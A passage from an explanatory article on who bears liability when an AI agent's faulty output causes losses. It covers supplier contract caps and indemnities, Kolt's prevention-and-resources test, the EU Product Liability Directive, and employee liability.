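If a court orders the company to pay its customers, the company can try to recover the money from its supplier, but how much it recovers depends largely on the contract. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to the fees the buyer paid over the previous year. If the company pays €4,000 a month for its agent and the outage costs it €600,000, it could recover at most €48,000 under such a cap, or 8% of the loss. The supplier may also disclaim any promise of accurate output, and some contracts require the buyer to cover claims that third parties bring against the supplier.

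Such clauses move losses between the two companies but don't normally bind anyone who hasn't agreed to them. If Mobley won, Workday would owe him damages regardless of its contracts with employers, although an indemnity clause might let it recover the money from those employers. A deployer also can't use a contract to avoid its duties under Article 26.

Kolt proposes allocating liability by asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. For version 5.4, the first test points to the software company, because its product team had told the agent to leave warnings out. If the agent had misread a complete log, the test would point more towards the supplier, which can measure how often its model makes this mistake. The second test may point to the richer party in both cases. Kolt's criterion doesn't settle what to do when the two tests give different results.

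Kolt points out that agency law holds specialists to a stricter standard of care than generalists. A supplier that sells an agent built for software releases might therefore owe more care than one that sells a general assistant. Large developers could respond by selling only general assistants and leaving specialised products to smaller firms, which have less money for testing and for compensating people who are harmed.

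European law covers only some of the harm that AI tools can cause. A new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract, but the directive only lets individuals claim, for injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. A business that lost a day's sales because of faulty software would have to rely on its contract or on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025.

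Employees are usually the least likely to pay. An injured outsider can often sue a careless employee as well as the employer, but the employer has more money and is generally liable for the employee's carelessness. California also requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct result of doing their jobs. The company would struggle to recover the €18,000 from Priya, who wrote a friendly reply and never claimed to approve anything. It could still discipline Priya, or Sam after the outage, and the rules on who compensates customers would do little to prevent that.
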